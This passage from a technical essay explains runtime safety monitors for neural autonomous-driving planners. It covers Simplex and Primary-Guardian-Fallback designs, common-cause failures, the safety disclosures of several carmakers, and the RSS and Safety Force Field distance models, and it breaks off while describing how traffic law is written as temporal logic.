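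Nesti and colleagues also protect the monitor from the software it supervises. Their neural network runs under Linux, while the monitor and the trusted controller run under a real-time operating system on the same chip. A hypervisor, software that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines, separates the two systems. The trusted side reads the sensors and operates the motors, so it can continue if Linux crashes or an attacker compromises it. The trusted side can also take control when the network's output arrives late, which is a risk because graphics processors are fast on average but have variable delays. At 20 m/s, a plan that arrives half a second late starts 10 m behind the car.

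Simplex shifts the burden of verification from the neural planner to the rest of the system. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a school of thought in which engineers heavily verify the trusted controller, the monitor and the switching logic so that the advanced controller can go unverified. This works well for a pendulum, but a controller that can bring a car to safety from any lane, among other road users, is itself hard to verify.

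Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checking the system during operation can replace verifying the fallback controller in advance, so the fallback controller can itself be a neural network. In one case study, a group of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks avoided collisions even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. This approach suits driving because the monitor can check one specific fallback plan far more easily than every plan the fallback controller might produce.

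### A second driving stack in parallel

A fallback that does more than brake in its lane needs its own perception and planning, in effect a second driving stack. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) compares several versions. In one, a reduced safety path without comfort functions runs continuously beside the normal path, and engineers develop it to the highest automotive integrity level. In another, a fallback path starts only after the main path fails. This uses less computing power, but a car moving at 20 m/s travels 20 m for every second the fallback takes to start.

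*Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) examines a BMW design with two channels that can each drive the car. The fallback channel has its own sensors and computer, and each channel diagnoses its own faults. Self-diagnosis can detect a dead sensor or a crashed computer, but a neural planner that overlooks a lorry may be working as built, in which case it produces no fault signal.

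Comparing the two channels' plans would expose some of these errors but would not show which channel is wrong. The plans may also differ harmlessly, for example when one channel waits behind a parked van and the other drives around it. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2019) recommends a deterministic, transparent supervisor whose design is coherent with the main channel's. Coherence should reduce needless interventions, but a flaw in any design decision the channels share could make both wrong at once.

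### Primary, Guardian and Fallback

Three systems can settle a yes-or-no question by majority vote. For example, a car can brake when at least two of its three sensors signal for braking. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) explains the trade-off in choosing how many votes to require. If one sensor were enough to trigger the brakes, the car would rarely miss a pedestrian but would brake for every phantom that any sensor detected. Requiring all three would make phantom braking rare, but the car would miss any pedestrian that even one sensor failed to detect.

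Voting does not work for a trajectory or the shape of a lane, because three systems may give three different answers. Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, therefore proposes a Primary-Guardian-Fallback (PGF) design. The Primary and the Fallback each produce an answer, and the Guardian only checks the Primary's. The car follows the Primary's answer if the Guardian accepts it, and the Fallback's otherwise.

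For a neural planner, the Primary is the planner and the Guardian is the monitor. The outcome depends on which parts are wrong:

| Primary's plan | Guardian's verdict | Plan the car follows | The whole system fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | Accepts (right) | Primary's | Never |
| Safe | Rejects (wrong) | Fallback's | If the Fallback's plan is unsafe |
| Unsafe | Rejects (right) | Fallback's | If the Fallback's plan is unsafe |
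| Unsafe | Accepts (wrong) | Primary's | Always |

The whole system fails only when at least two parts are wrong. Suppose each part is wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others. There are three possible pairs, and each pair is wrong together with probability $e^2$, so the system fails with probability at most $3e^2$. Counting the case of three wrong parts only once gives the exact value:

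$$P_{fail} = 3e^2(1-e) + e^3 = 3e^2 - 2e^3$$

If each part's error rate $e$ is 1 in 10,000, the system fails about 3 times in 100 million. In *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz present as a theorem that the system's error shrinks with the square of the parts' error, as in majority voting.

Now add one shared cause that makes at least two parts fail together once in 100,000 times:

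$$P_{fail} \approx 10^{-5} + 3 \times 10^{-8} \approx 1.003 \times 10^{-5}$$

This is over 300 times worse. Improving the individual parts hardly helps, because the shared cause alone keeps the failure rate at 1 in 100,000. Testing each part separately would not reveal the problem, because a part that fails once in 10,000 times would still meet its target if a tenth of its failures came from the shared cause.

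Independence is a particularly demanding assumption for the Guardian, because it implies that the Guardian misses only 1 in 10,000 of the Primary's unsafe plans, which tend to arise in scenes that are difficult for any system. If the Guardian missed 1 in 100 of them, the whole system would fail at least once in a million, over 30 times the calculated rate. The Guardian could still judge 9,999 in 10,000 plans correctly overall, because nearly all of them are safe. A developer therefore needs to know what share of the Primary's unsafe plans the Guardian catches.

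The unit of $e$ matters too. If $e$ is the probability of failure per plan and the car makes ten plans a second, 3 failures in 100 million plans means one failure about every 930 hours. The calculation also assumes that the switch never fails. TTTech Auto's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4* presents an architecture by the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz that treats the decision system as a separate, fourth subsystem. If the decision system failed once in 10 million times, it would add more than three times as much risk as the other three subsystems together.

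The Guardian does not check the Fallback's plan. The US patent *Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes a process that validates the primary output, the secondary output and a previously stored output, then selects one that passed. This catches some bad fallback plans, but if the same validator checks all three outputs, a single error in it can cause it to approve them all.

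### Why a learned scorer is not an independent check

DrivoR and SafeDrive score their own candidate plans before choosing one. DrivoR's scorer is not an independent checker, because it shares its representation of the scene with the trajectory decoder, which is the doer. If that representation leaves out a cyclist, both parts can be wrong in the same scene. The last row of the PGF table covers this case.

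A scorer inside the planner ranks candidates, so it still selects a plan when all of them are unsafe, unless a developer adds a minimum score and a fallback. Its criteria are learned, so retraining the planner may change them. The scorer can improve the planner and so reduce $e$ for the Primary, but it does not provide a Guardian.

A network that combines several sensors may not gain the benefit of redundancy. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz illustrate this with an artificial problem in which each of three sensors is wrong with probability $e$. Two of the sensors, which stand for radar and lidar, are easy to learn from, and the third, which stands for a camera, is hard. Training a separate system for each sensor and taking a vote quickly brings the error down to the order of $e^2$. If one network is trained on all three, the error stays at $e$ for roughly $1/e$ times as long as it takes to learn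 the hard sensor alone. The example shows that the problem can occur but does not measure how often it does in driving, and their company, Mobileye, has a commercial interest in training the systems separately.

### The usual shared causes

| Shared cause | How it makes several parts fail | Partial remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensors | Low sun blinds a camera that both the planner and the monitor use | Give the monitor a different type of sensor |
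| Training data | Neither the planner nor the monitor's detector has learned from images of overturned lorries | Use separate datasets, or a detector that does not learn |
| Maps | Both parts follow a lane that roadworks have moved | Compare the map with what the sensors detect |
| Hardware | A single power supply or computer serves both parts | Separate the supplies and computers |
| Requirements | Two teams both read "stop for a school bus" as applying only to buses in their own lane | Have someone else review the requirement itself |

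Different types of sensors can still fail together. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the methods behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives without the driver having to watch the road. They note that radar and lidar may both miss a stationary object because the algorithms for both sometimes struggle to separate it from the background. Road conditions can also affect both a system and its fallback. If a car loses steering control on ice and the fallback is to brake in a straight line, the ice also weakens the braking.

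To reduce shared errors, BMW trains the radar, lidar and camera networks on independent datasets and analyses the training tools for faults that could affect safety. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) backs up its AI-based perception with a deterministic path that uses no AI. This removes gaps in the training data as a shared cause of failure, but both paths can still fail if they depend on the same damaged sensor.

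Misunderstood requirements are harder to deal with, because separate sensors, teams and computers can all correctly implement the same wrong requirement. Werling and colleagues attribute a significant share of software faults to poor or incorrect specifications rather than programming errors. A symbolic monitor helps here because a traffic lawyer or an assessor can read an explicit rule and object to it. But if the monitor's developers copied the rule from the planner's specification, the planner and the monitor will agree in every test, even if the rule is wrong.

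### How much testing independence can save

Werling and colleagues explain why developers want to rely on independence. In their example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of three sensors detect the person. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. To allow for the limited data, the researchers add one to each count of misses and two to the number of encounters, which gives failure probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. For unequal probabilities, the two-of-three formula becomes

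$$p = p_1p_2 + p_1p_3 + p_2p_3 - 2p_1p_2p_3 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-5}$$

To reach the same estimate by testing the car as a whole, BMW would need about 100,000 stops without a failure. The redundant design appears to reduce the data needed by a factor of 100.

The saving depends on the assumption that the sensors fail independently, which 1,000 encounters can barely test. If a shared cause made the sensors fail together once in 100,000 encounters, the calculated failure rate would almost double, but the test would have only about a 1 percent chance of including such a failure. Showing with 95 percent confidence that joint failures are rarer than this would take about 300,000 encounters without a joint failure, which is more data than the method was meant to save.

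In BMW's full method, engineers look for conditions that affect several sensors, recreate rare ones on a test track and include the dependencies in a simulation of the whole system, rather than simply assuming independence. This is reasonable, but it finds only the shared causes that the engineers think to investigate.

### What companies disclose

BMW has published the most complete account of a check on a production car. Its Personal Pilot L3 drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. A comfort channel drives the car using combined data from all the sensors, while each sensor channel separately supplies data for its own safety constraint. If the car's current state violates at least two of these constraints, the system switches to a safe fallback trajectory. Werling and colleagues liken the design to PGF.

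In their simplified version, the safety check in each channel is a short calculation of a speed-dependent distance, of the kind proposed by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Neural networks supply the positions and speeds of other vehicles, so the check applies symbolic criteria to neural estimates. The calculation also uses the position of the lane and the car's own speed, and the example neglects errors in both. The system has regulatory approval, so someone outside BMW has examined it. The claim that the cars perform as expected in the field comes from BMW itself, and the paper includes a warning that its example figures are not fully realistic.

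Mobileye divides its perception into a camera-only subsystem and a radar and lidar subsystem. In *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020), it described them as the basis for two completely separate self-driving systems. According to Mobileye's safety methodology, the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the two subsystems' miss probabilities, which holds only if they miss objects independently. Separate sensors make independence more plausible, but it remains an assumption until somebody measures how often both subsystems miss the same object. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) want companies to be transparent about which risks they consider reasonable. Publishing the rate of joint misses would make those risks much easier to judge.

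NVIDIA's software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA pairs an end-to-end stack, which does the core driving, with a parallel classical safety stack. On its product page, NVIDIA calls the second stack "safety-certified" but does not name the certifier or the standard. It also does not explain how the car chooses between the stacks when they disagree, which is the most important fact for classifying the design. The system is Level 2, so the driver must supervise it and is a further fallback. NVIDIA says active safety features contributed to the car's five-star Euro NCAP rating. That rating is independent evidence, but it does not show how often the classical stack corrects the end-to-end one.

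*Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026), from General Motors (GM), describes guardrails that act directly on trajectories and cover physics, drivable space and safety margins. The guardrails can use the decoded objects and map, which come from the same sensor encoders that feed the planner. If an encoder missed a cyclist, a guardrail that sets a minimum distance to the cyclist would fail, though a limit on acceleration would still work. Agarwal concedes that adding guardrails to a pure end-to-end model leaves validation difficult, and presents GM's additional structure as the answer. The article gives no test results for the guardrails.

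Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes a separate onboard validation layer that verifies the trajectories from the company's generative model. The article also lists "signals for trajectory validation" among the outputs of the World Decoder, the component that generates the trajectories. If the validation layer relies on those signals, an error in the decoder could affect both the plan and the check.

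In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* described an independent, "AI-based" layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, using techniques such as reinforcement learning. It is therefore not a purely symbolic monitor, even if some of its limits are explicit formulas. Waymo does not disclose which parts are learned, which laws the layer covers, how often it is wrong or what the car does after a rejection.

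Neither Waymo's crash statistics nor the school-bus violation in Austin isolates the layer's effect. The violation happened a month after Waymo first described the layer, and it is unclear whether the layer had a rule for stopped school buses at the time.

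## Checking feasibility and safe distance

Some plans are unusable regardless of what other road users do. The waypoints may stop halfway, or they may describe a turn the car cannot make. A monitor can catch these faults with a clock, a map and basic physics.

Stahl, Eicher and colleagues (2020), in *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles*, looked for a systematic way to find all the checks that a plan needs. They modelled the surroundings of an autonomous race car, went through every point of contact between the car and something else, and asked what could go wrong there. This gave them six conditions for a safe trajectory:

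- The car has perceived everything in the scene correctly.
- The car does not hit fixed objects or cause a collision with other road users.
- The trajectory matches the car's actual position.
- The tyres have enough grip for it.
- The steering, engine and brakes can carry it out.
- It obeys the traffic or race rules.

Their monitor, the Supervisor, rejects a trajectory that breaks any condition it checks. It does not check perception, which another part of the car has to guarantee. The researchers concede that their procedure cannot prove the list of conditions complete.

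### Whether the car can drive the plan

The simplest checks are on the data. A plan in the Alpamayo format should have 64 rows of finite numbers and start close to the car's measured position. A path that starts 3 m to the left of the car should fail, even if it is otherwise flawless.

Speeds and accelerations calculated from the positions are sensitive to rounding. If the planner rounds its positions to the nearest centimetre and the rows are 0.1 s apart, the calculated acceleration can be wrong by up to 2 m/s², enough for the monitor to reject a gentle plan or pass a violent one. The planner can avoid this by also sending its accelerations and curvatures, provided the monitor checks that they agree with the positions.

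The tightest turn depends on the wheelbase $L$ (the distance between the axles) and the largest steering angle $\delta_{max}$. The curvature $\kappa$ must satisfy

$$|\kappa| \le \frac{\tan \delta_{max}}{L}$$

With a wheelbase of 2.8 m and a steering angle of 35 degrees, the limit is 0.25 per metre, a circle with a radius of 4 m. No car can drive that circle at 20 m/s, because the sideways acceleration $v^2\kappa$ would be 100 m/s², about ten times gravity. The Supervisor therefore also checks braking and cornering together against the available grip. In a simple tyre model, and after cancelling the car's mass, the condition is

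$$\sqrt{a^2 + (v^2\kappa)^2} \le \mu g$$

where $a$ is the acceleration along the path, $g$ is gravity and $\mu$ is the friction coefficient between tyre and road. Suppose a plan brakes at 6 m/s² in a bend with a radius of 100 m, at 20 m/s. Cornering takes 4 m/s², so the combined demand is 7.2 m/s². A dry road with $\mu = 0.8$ offers 7.8 m/s² and the plan passes. A wet road with $\mu = 0.5$ offers 4.9 m/s² and it fails.

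At each step, the monitor lays the car's outline over the map to check whether it overlaps a fixed obstacle or crosses the edge of the road. It uses the outline because a car can have two wheels on the pavement while its centre is still on the road.

### Whether the plan arrives in time

The monitor also has to notice when plans arrive late or stop arriving. Moller, Neher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, extend the Supervisor with a time safeguard. If $t_{recv}$ is the time at which the last valid trajectory arrived, the monitor raises a fault as soon as

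$$t - t_{recv} > T_{max}$$

They do not set a value for $T_{max}$ but cite a benchmark of 100 ms for self-driving cars, compared with 700 to 1,500 ms for a human driver to react. The monitor does not need to detect whether the planner crashed, ran slowly or lost its connection.

The monitor has deadlines too. Moller and colleagues ran theirs on an 800 MHz automotive processor with a real-time operating system and, for comparison, on a fast desktop system running Ubuntu. Each machine checked the same recorded trajectories:

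| | Automotive processor | Desktop system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time per check | 1.10 ms | 0.17 ms |
| Longest time | 1.20 ms | 1.53 ms |
| Largest deviation from the average | 9.3% | 779% |

The desktop was over six times faster on average but had the slower worst case, which is what a safety engineer has to design for. Both machines finished far inside 100 ms, though, so the choice hardly matters for checks this small. It would matter more for heavier ones. The 1.10 ms covers limits on acceleration, curvature and turning rate, plus some scores for comfort and for staying near a reference path, but no check for obstacles. Moller and colleagues also saw messages take longer to reach the monitor when the network was busy, and a faster processor does not fix that delay.

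The monitor has not yet been tested in a moving car. In a test with artificial gaps between the recorded trajectories, it detected the delays and logged a warning, but it had no fallback to trigger.

### The following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

None of these checks would flag a car that follows another at 20 m/s with a gap of 10 m. The Supervisor's rule for moving vehicles comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the model that Mobileye published in 2017.

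Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues start by giving up on absolute safety. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop its neighbours from driving into it, and the only way to avoid that risk is to stay parked. They aim instead for a car that never causes a collision and allows for reasonable mistakes by others. For a car following another, this means keeping enough distance to stop if the one ahead suddenly brakes hard. The minimum distance, from front bumper to rear bumper, is

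$$d_{min} = \left[ v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2} a_{acc}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho a_{acc})^2}{2 a_{min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2 a_{max}} \right]_+$$

- $v_r$ is the speed of the rear car, here the ego vehicle.
- $v_f$ is the speed of the car in front.
- $\rho$ is the response time, from the moment the gap becomes too small until the rear car brakes.
- $a_{acc}$ is the most the rear car may accelerate during the response time.
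- $a_{min}$ is the least braking that the rear car then applies.
- $a_{max}$ is the hardest braking expected of the car in front.
- $[\;]_+$ replaces a negative result with zero.

Take the earlier scene in which both cars travel at 20 m/s with a gap of 45 m. Let the response time be 0.5 s, the acceleration during it up to 2 m/s², the ego vehicle's braking at least 4 m/s² and the other car's braking at most 8 m/s². In the worst case the ego vehicle covers 10.25 m during the response time and reaches 21 m/s. It needs another 55.1 m to stop. The car ahead stops in 25 m. The required distance is

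$$10.25 + 55.1 - 25 \approx 40.4 \text{ m}$$

so the plan to hold 20 m/s passes. With a gap of 10 m it fails by a wide margin.

If the car ahead now brakes at 8 m/s², the required distance rises as that car slows and exceeds the actual gap after 0.23 s. A monitor that checks ten times a second detects this at 0.3 s and rejects any plan that still holds speed. By then, about 0.07 s of the half-second response time has passed, and the rest has to cover switching to another plan and building up brake pressure. Sensor delays also use up part of the half second. If the ego vehicle holds its speed until the response time ends and then brakes at 4 m/s², it stops about 5 m behind the other car. If it instead accelerates at 2 m/s² during the response time, it stops with the bumpers just touching. The formula includes no margin, so a developer who wants one, for instance to allow for errors in the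 measured gap, has to add it.

### Sideways distance and the proper response

Cars side by side are far too close lengthwise, so RSS has a second distance for sideways movement. It assumes that both cars accelerate towards each other for the response time and then brake sideways until neither is drifting. If car 1 is on the left and speeds to the right count as positive, the minimum sideways distance is

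$$d_{lat} = m + \left[ \frac{v_1 + v_{1,\rho}}{2}\rho + \frac{v_{1,\rho}^2}{2a_{b}} - \left( \frac{v_2 + v_{2,\rho}}{2}\rho - \frac{v_{2,\rho}^2}{2a_{b}} \right) \right]_+$$

Here $v_{1,\rho} = v_1 + \rho a_s$ and $v_{2,\rho} = v_2 - \rho a_s$ are the sideways speeds after the response time, $a_s$ is the sideways acceleration, $a_b$ is the sideways braking and $m$ is a small margin that allows for the fact that no car holds a perfectly straight line. With a response time of 0.5 s, $a_s = a_b = 1$ m/s² and $m = 0.1$ m, two cars that keep to their lanes need 0.6 m between them. If one drifts towards the other at 0.5 m/s, they need 1.2 m. On a bend, RSS measures both distances relative to the lane, so following the curve does not count as sideways movement.

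A situation is dangerous only when the distance along the road and the sideways distance are both too short. The required reaction, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the proper response, depends on which distance became too short last. When a car closes in from behind, the distance along the road is the last to become too short. The rear car may then accelerate by at most $a_{acc}$ during the response time, and after that it must brake by at least $a_{min}$ until the distance is safe again. If it has already stopped, it must stay stopped. The front car must not brake harder than $a_{max}$. When the cars are side by side, the sideways distance is the last to become too short, and both cars must stop drifting towards each other.

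This distinction matters when another car cuts in. A monitor that applied only the following-distance formula would brake at 4 m/s² whenever a car merged 30 m ahead. Under RSS, the driver who cut in has failed to respond properly. The ego vehicle must still avoid a collision if it can do so without causing another, but it may restore the gap more gently.

In a similar case from the Supervisor's simulated tests, both distances to an overtaking car fell below their minimum while the ego vehicle was slightly in front. Stahl and colleagues count this moment as safe because the race rules make the rear car responsible. Later the other car cut in, and the Supervisor raised the alarm before the crash. It also judged the rest of the 32 simulated scenarios correctly, although the researchers left a wide interval in which either verdict counted as correct. It never raised an alarm on recordings from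 a real race car, but that car had kept large distances, so the result is little evidence of how the Supervisor would avoid false alarms in close traffic.

### Why no collision follows

The argument works like a proof by induction. A collision cannot happen while the situation is safe, because the two cars must first come too close both along the road and to the side. At the instant this happens, the gap along the road (or to the side) is exactly the minimum, which is by definition large enough for a car that responds properly to avoid a collision. The response continues until the situation is safe again or the car has stopped, without a collision in either case. The same reasoning applies the next time the gap becomes too small.

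Every other car on the road places a limit on the ego vehicle's acceleration, and the ego vehicle obeys the strictest one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose the rules so that these limits never conflict on a road where all lanes run the same way. For example, the rules don't require a car to speed up when another approaches fast from behind, because it might then have to accelerate and brake at once. Junctions need right-of-way rules as well, because a car crossing the ego vehicle's path there appears to be moving sideways towards it at high speed.

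*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) independently confirms the car-following part. It models RSS in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion, and proves the rule safe and optimal. It also translates the model into Python code so that the proof still applies to the program.

In the 45 m example, the guarantee holds only if whatever replaces a rejected plan brakes at 4 m/s² or more within half a second.

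### Choosing the numbers

Small changes in the parameters can reverse the verdict on the 45 m plan:

| Change to the example | Required distance | Verdict at 45 m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40.4 m | Accept |
| Ego vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 22.0 m | Accept |
| Car ahead may brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m | Reject |
| Car ahead is travelling at 15 m/s | 51.3 m | Reject |
| Response time is 1 s | 56.5 m | Reject |
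| Car ahead could stop instantly | 65.4 m | Reject |

The ego vehicle's assumed braking has the largest effect on the safe distance. Entering 6 m/s² almost halves it, but the fallback must then brake that hard every time, even with worn tyres and a full load, and the driver behind has to cope with it.

The maximum braking to assume for the other car is harder to set because the ego vehicle cannot inspect that car's brakes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that a high value covers nearly every car on the road but leads to very defensive driving, and that an infinite value treats every moving car as if it were standing still. They want regulators to set reasonable values, since these determine what drivers may expect of one another. Somebody has to decide how rare a hard-braking car must be before the monitor may ignore it, because the mathematics cannot determine that threshold.

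The IEEE 2846 standard makes such choices explicit. According to IEEE's *VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, the 2022 edition defines a minimum set of assumptions about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users in a set of scenarios. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) explains that the assumptions concern how other road users move and that the standard covers pedestrians and cyclists as well as vehicles. In the car-following example, a designer would have to state how hard the car ahead might brake, but could still choose between RSS and other models.

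A companion document, IEEE 3321 (2024), describes methods for finding suitable values, updating them as a scene develops and validating them. The working group warns on its page that complying with the document does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. The two documents are useful to an assessor mainly as a source of questions. For example, a developer who has written "8 m/s²" into a monitor should be able to say where the number came from and what share of cars can exceed it.

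### Friction, slopes and uncertainty

RSS takes the braking values as given, but on a real road they change from one bend to the next. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines how this affects the following distance. Intel, which owned Mobileye, funded the study and employed Weast, so the criticism comes from people who wanted RSS to work.

Koopman and colleagues first found that the formula compares only where the two cars stop, although they can collide before then. Suppose both travel at 20 m/s and the other values are unchanged, but the ego vehicle brakes at 9 m/s² and the car ahead is an old van that brakes at only 5 m/s². The formula gives a required distance of zero because the ego vehicle stops so much sooner. Yet the ego vehicle gains 2.4 m on the van during the response time and the first second of braking, so it would hit the van if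 the gap were smaller than that. The original proof does not cover this case because it assumes the rear car has the weaker brakes. Koopman and colleagues add a term for the moment when both cars have the same speed, and a monitor should use their version if its parameters allow the ego vehicle to brake harder than the car ahead.

The physical conditions are more troublesome because they can reduce the braking available. On a 10 percent downhill slope, gravity reduces each car's braking by about 1 m/s², which increases the required distance in the example from 40.4 to 55.2 m. Cornering uses part of the grip, leaving only 2.8 m/s² for braking on the wet bend described earlier, well below the 4 m/s² used in the example.

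Ice increases the required distance most when the ego vehicle is on it and the car ahead is not. If both cars are on ice and can brake at only 1 m/s², the required distance is 31 m, less than on a dry road. If the ego vehicle is on ice and the car ahead is on dry tarmac, the required distance is 206 m. Koopman and colleagues describe how this can happen on one stretch of snowy road, when the first car brakes in cleared wheel tracks and the second is slightly to one side of them.

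A low friction estimate can therefore be dangerous, even though it seems cautious. Stahl and colleagues suggest always underestimating the grip, which is right for checking whether the ego vehicle can follow its own plan. But if the monitor assumed that both cars could brake at only 3 m/s², it would require a gap of only 17 m. With 3 m/s² for the ego vehicle and 8 m/s² for the car ahead, it would require 59 m. The safe assumption is low grip for the ego vehicle and high grip for the car ahead. The grip of the car ahead is difficult to measure, and *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) considers a system that estimates it with a data-driven model.

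Koopman and colleagues calculated the safe following distance for two cars at 25 m/s under a range of braking abilities and got results from 1.4 m to 727 m. A monitor that always used the largest value would be safe, but people would not want to ride in the car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already allowed for different parameters on wet or icy roads, but the car still has to determine which set applies.

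The proposed remedy is to divide the conditions for which the car is designed into many small regions, called micro operational design domains (micro-ODDs). One region might be a flat, dry motorway at 54 to 56 mph, and another a hill with patches of ice. Engineers work out a safe distance for the worst case within each region, and the car switches between regions as conditions change. It can switch early, for instance before a bridge in near-freezing weather. The proof then holds inside each region, and the remaining uncertainty is whether the car has picked the right one. This is an improvement because engineers can test each region on a track, but it does not help when conditions change without warning during an emergency stop.

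### Dense traffic and the Safety Force Field

Longer safe distances reduce the number of cars a road can carry, even when it is dry and flat. With cars 4.5 m long travelling at 20 m/s, a lane carries about 1,600 cars an hour with 40.4 m gaps and about 2,700 with 22 m gaps. Mobileye argues in *Vision Zero* (2019) that RSS should enable agile driving and that overly defensive cars would block traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that shorter distances are justified because a robotic car usually reacts faster than a person and can brake more effectively. This argument is reasonable for steady driving in a lane, as long as the car's actual braking and reaction time match the values in the formula.

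Merging into a slow queue is a harder case. At 3 m/s, the example's parameters require 3.2 m between cars. A car 4.5 m long therefore needs a gap of about 11 m to enter with a safe distance in front and behind, and gaps that long are rare in queues at that speed. Human drivers edge in diagonally until another driver lets them in.

Nistér, Lee and colleagues (2019) use this manoeuvre in *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* to argue for NVIDIA's alternative. They do not name RSS, but they object to any method that measures the two distances separately and requires at least one of them to be safe. The Safety Force Field gives each road user a safety procedure, such as braking firmly while following the lane. A car's claimed set is the space it could occupy at each moment from the start of this procedure until it stops. When two claimed sets are about to overlap, both road users must do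 at least as much to prevent it as their safety procedures would. The sets do not grow while the cars carry out the procedures, so if everyone complies, the sets never overlap and the cars never touch.

When one car follows another, the Safety Force Field is almost equivalent to RSS. With the braking values of the example, the claimed sets touch at a gap of 25 m, which is also the RSS distance for a response time of zero. NVIDIA leaves each road user to add its own allowance for reaction time. The methods differ when cars meet at an angle. The Safety Force Field compares the actual shapes in space and time, so a car can edge into a gap at low speed as long as everyone could still stop. According to NVIDIA, it also works in car parks and on roads without lane markings, where it is unclear which direction counts as sideways.

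Mobileye's *Innovation Requires Originality* (2019) calls the Safety Force Field a close replica of RSS and matches the terms of the two models one by one. Both companies had products to sell, and Mobileye's technical objection is more useful to a monitor's designer than the dispute over who came first. Mobileye found no full definition of the safety procedure in NVIDIA's paper, only one example that it considered too simple. Without a definition, nobody can calculate whether a given plan passes. Mobileye's reply does not address the merging example.

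## Writing traffic rules that a monitor can evaluate

A plan can keep every distance that RSS requires and still take the car through a red light. To catch this, a monitor needs traffic law in a form it can evaluate, but legislators write laws for people. Germany's road traffic regulations, the StVO, allow overtaking only at a "substantially higher" speed than the other vehicle's and require the driver to move back "as soon as possible". The monitor receives 64 rows of positions and headings, so it can check these rules only if both phrases have numerical definitions.

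### From a sentence of law to a formula

In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues translated German motorway law into temporal logic in four steps. They gathered the relevant statutes and court decisions, restated each rule in precise everyday language, defined the terms it uses and combined those terms into a formula. Lawyers can review the restated rule before the formula is written.

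Most of the defined terms are predicates, which are statements that are true or false of the scene at one moment, such as "the signal is red". Each predicate needs its own calculation. Maierhofer and colleagues define one car as behind another if its front bumper is behind the other's rear bumper, and two cars as in the same lane if both touch at least one of the same lanes. A car that straddles a line is therefore in two lanes and must satisfy the rules for both.

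In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017) write a rule's formula and define its predicates in separate steps. They first write the formula with undefined predicates such as "maintains a safe distance". They then define each predicate concretely, verify the definition with the theorem prover Isabelle and generate the monitor's code from the verified definitions. This protects against programming errors, but a theorem prover cannot establish that a definition matches what the legislator meant.

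Many driving rules concern a sequence of moments, so the formula also needs temporal operators. "Always" requires a condition to hold from now on, and "eventually" requires it to hold at least once. "A until B" requires A to hold at every step before B becomes true. The table applies them to a car that waits at a red light and then drives on, assuming that nothing changes after step 4:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
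| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The signal is green | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The car is before the line | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Always: the signal is green | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Eventually: the signal is red | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The car is before the line until the signal is green | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row is a rule for red lights, and its verdict at step 1 covers the whole plan. The standard "until" also requires the signal to turn green at some point, so a car waiting at a light that never changes would violate the rule.

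Three temporal logics are common in this work:

| Logic | What it can express | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear temporal logic (LTL) | The order of events | Stay before the line until the signal is green |
| Metric temporal logic (MTL) | Time limits as well | Restore the gap within 3 s of a cut-in |
| Signal temporal logic (STL) | Time limits and measured quantities, with a margin | Always drive at 22 m/s or less |

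In *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff reject LTL because it cannot model durations. With steps of 0.1 s, an engineer could represent 3 s by chaining thirty "next step" operators, but the rule would be wrong if the step length changed.

Their earlier motorway rules use MTL to deal with cars that cut in. In slightly simplified form, the rule for following distance is

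$$G\big(\text{same lane} \wedge \text{other car in front} \wedge \neg O_{[0,t_c]}(\text{cut-in starts}) \Rightarrow \text{safe distance}\big)$$

Here $G$ means "always", $\neg$ "not", $\wedge$ "and", and $O_{[0,t_c]}$ "at least once in the last $t_c$ seconds". The ego vehicle must keep a safe distance from the car in front unless that car began to cut in less than $t_c$ seconds ago. To evaluate this rule, the monitor has to store recent data.

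### The speed limit and the STL margin

A speed limit looks like a single comparison, but Maierhofer and colleagues found four limits in German motorway law, and the car must obey all of them:

- the limit for the lane
- the limit for the type of vehicle
- a speed at which the car can avoid vehicles beyond its field of view
- a speed at which it can respond comfortably to signs and other regulations ahead

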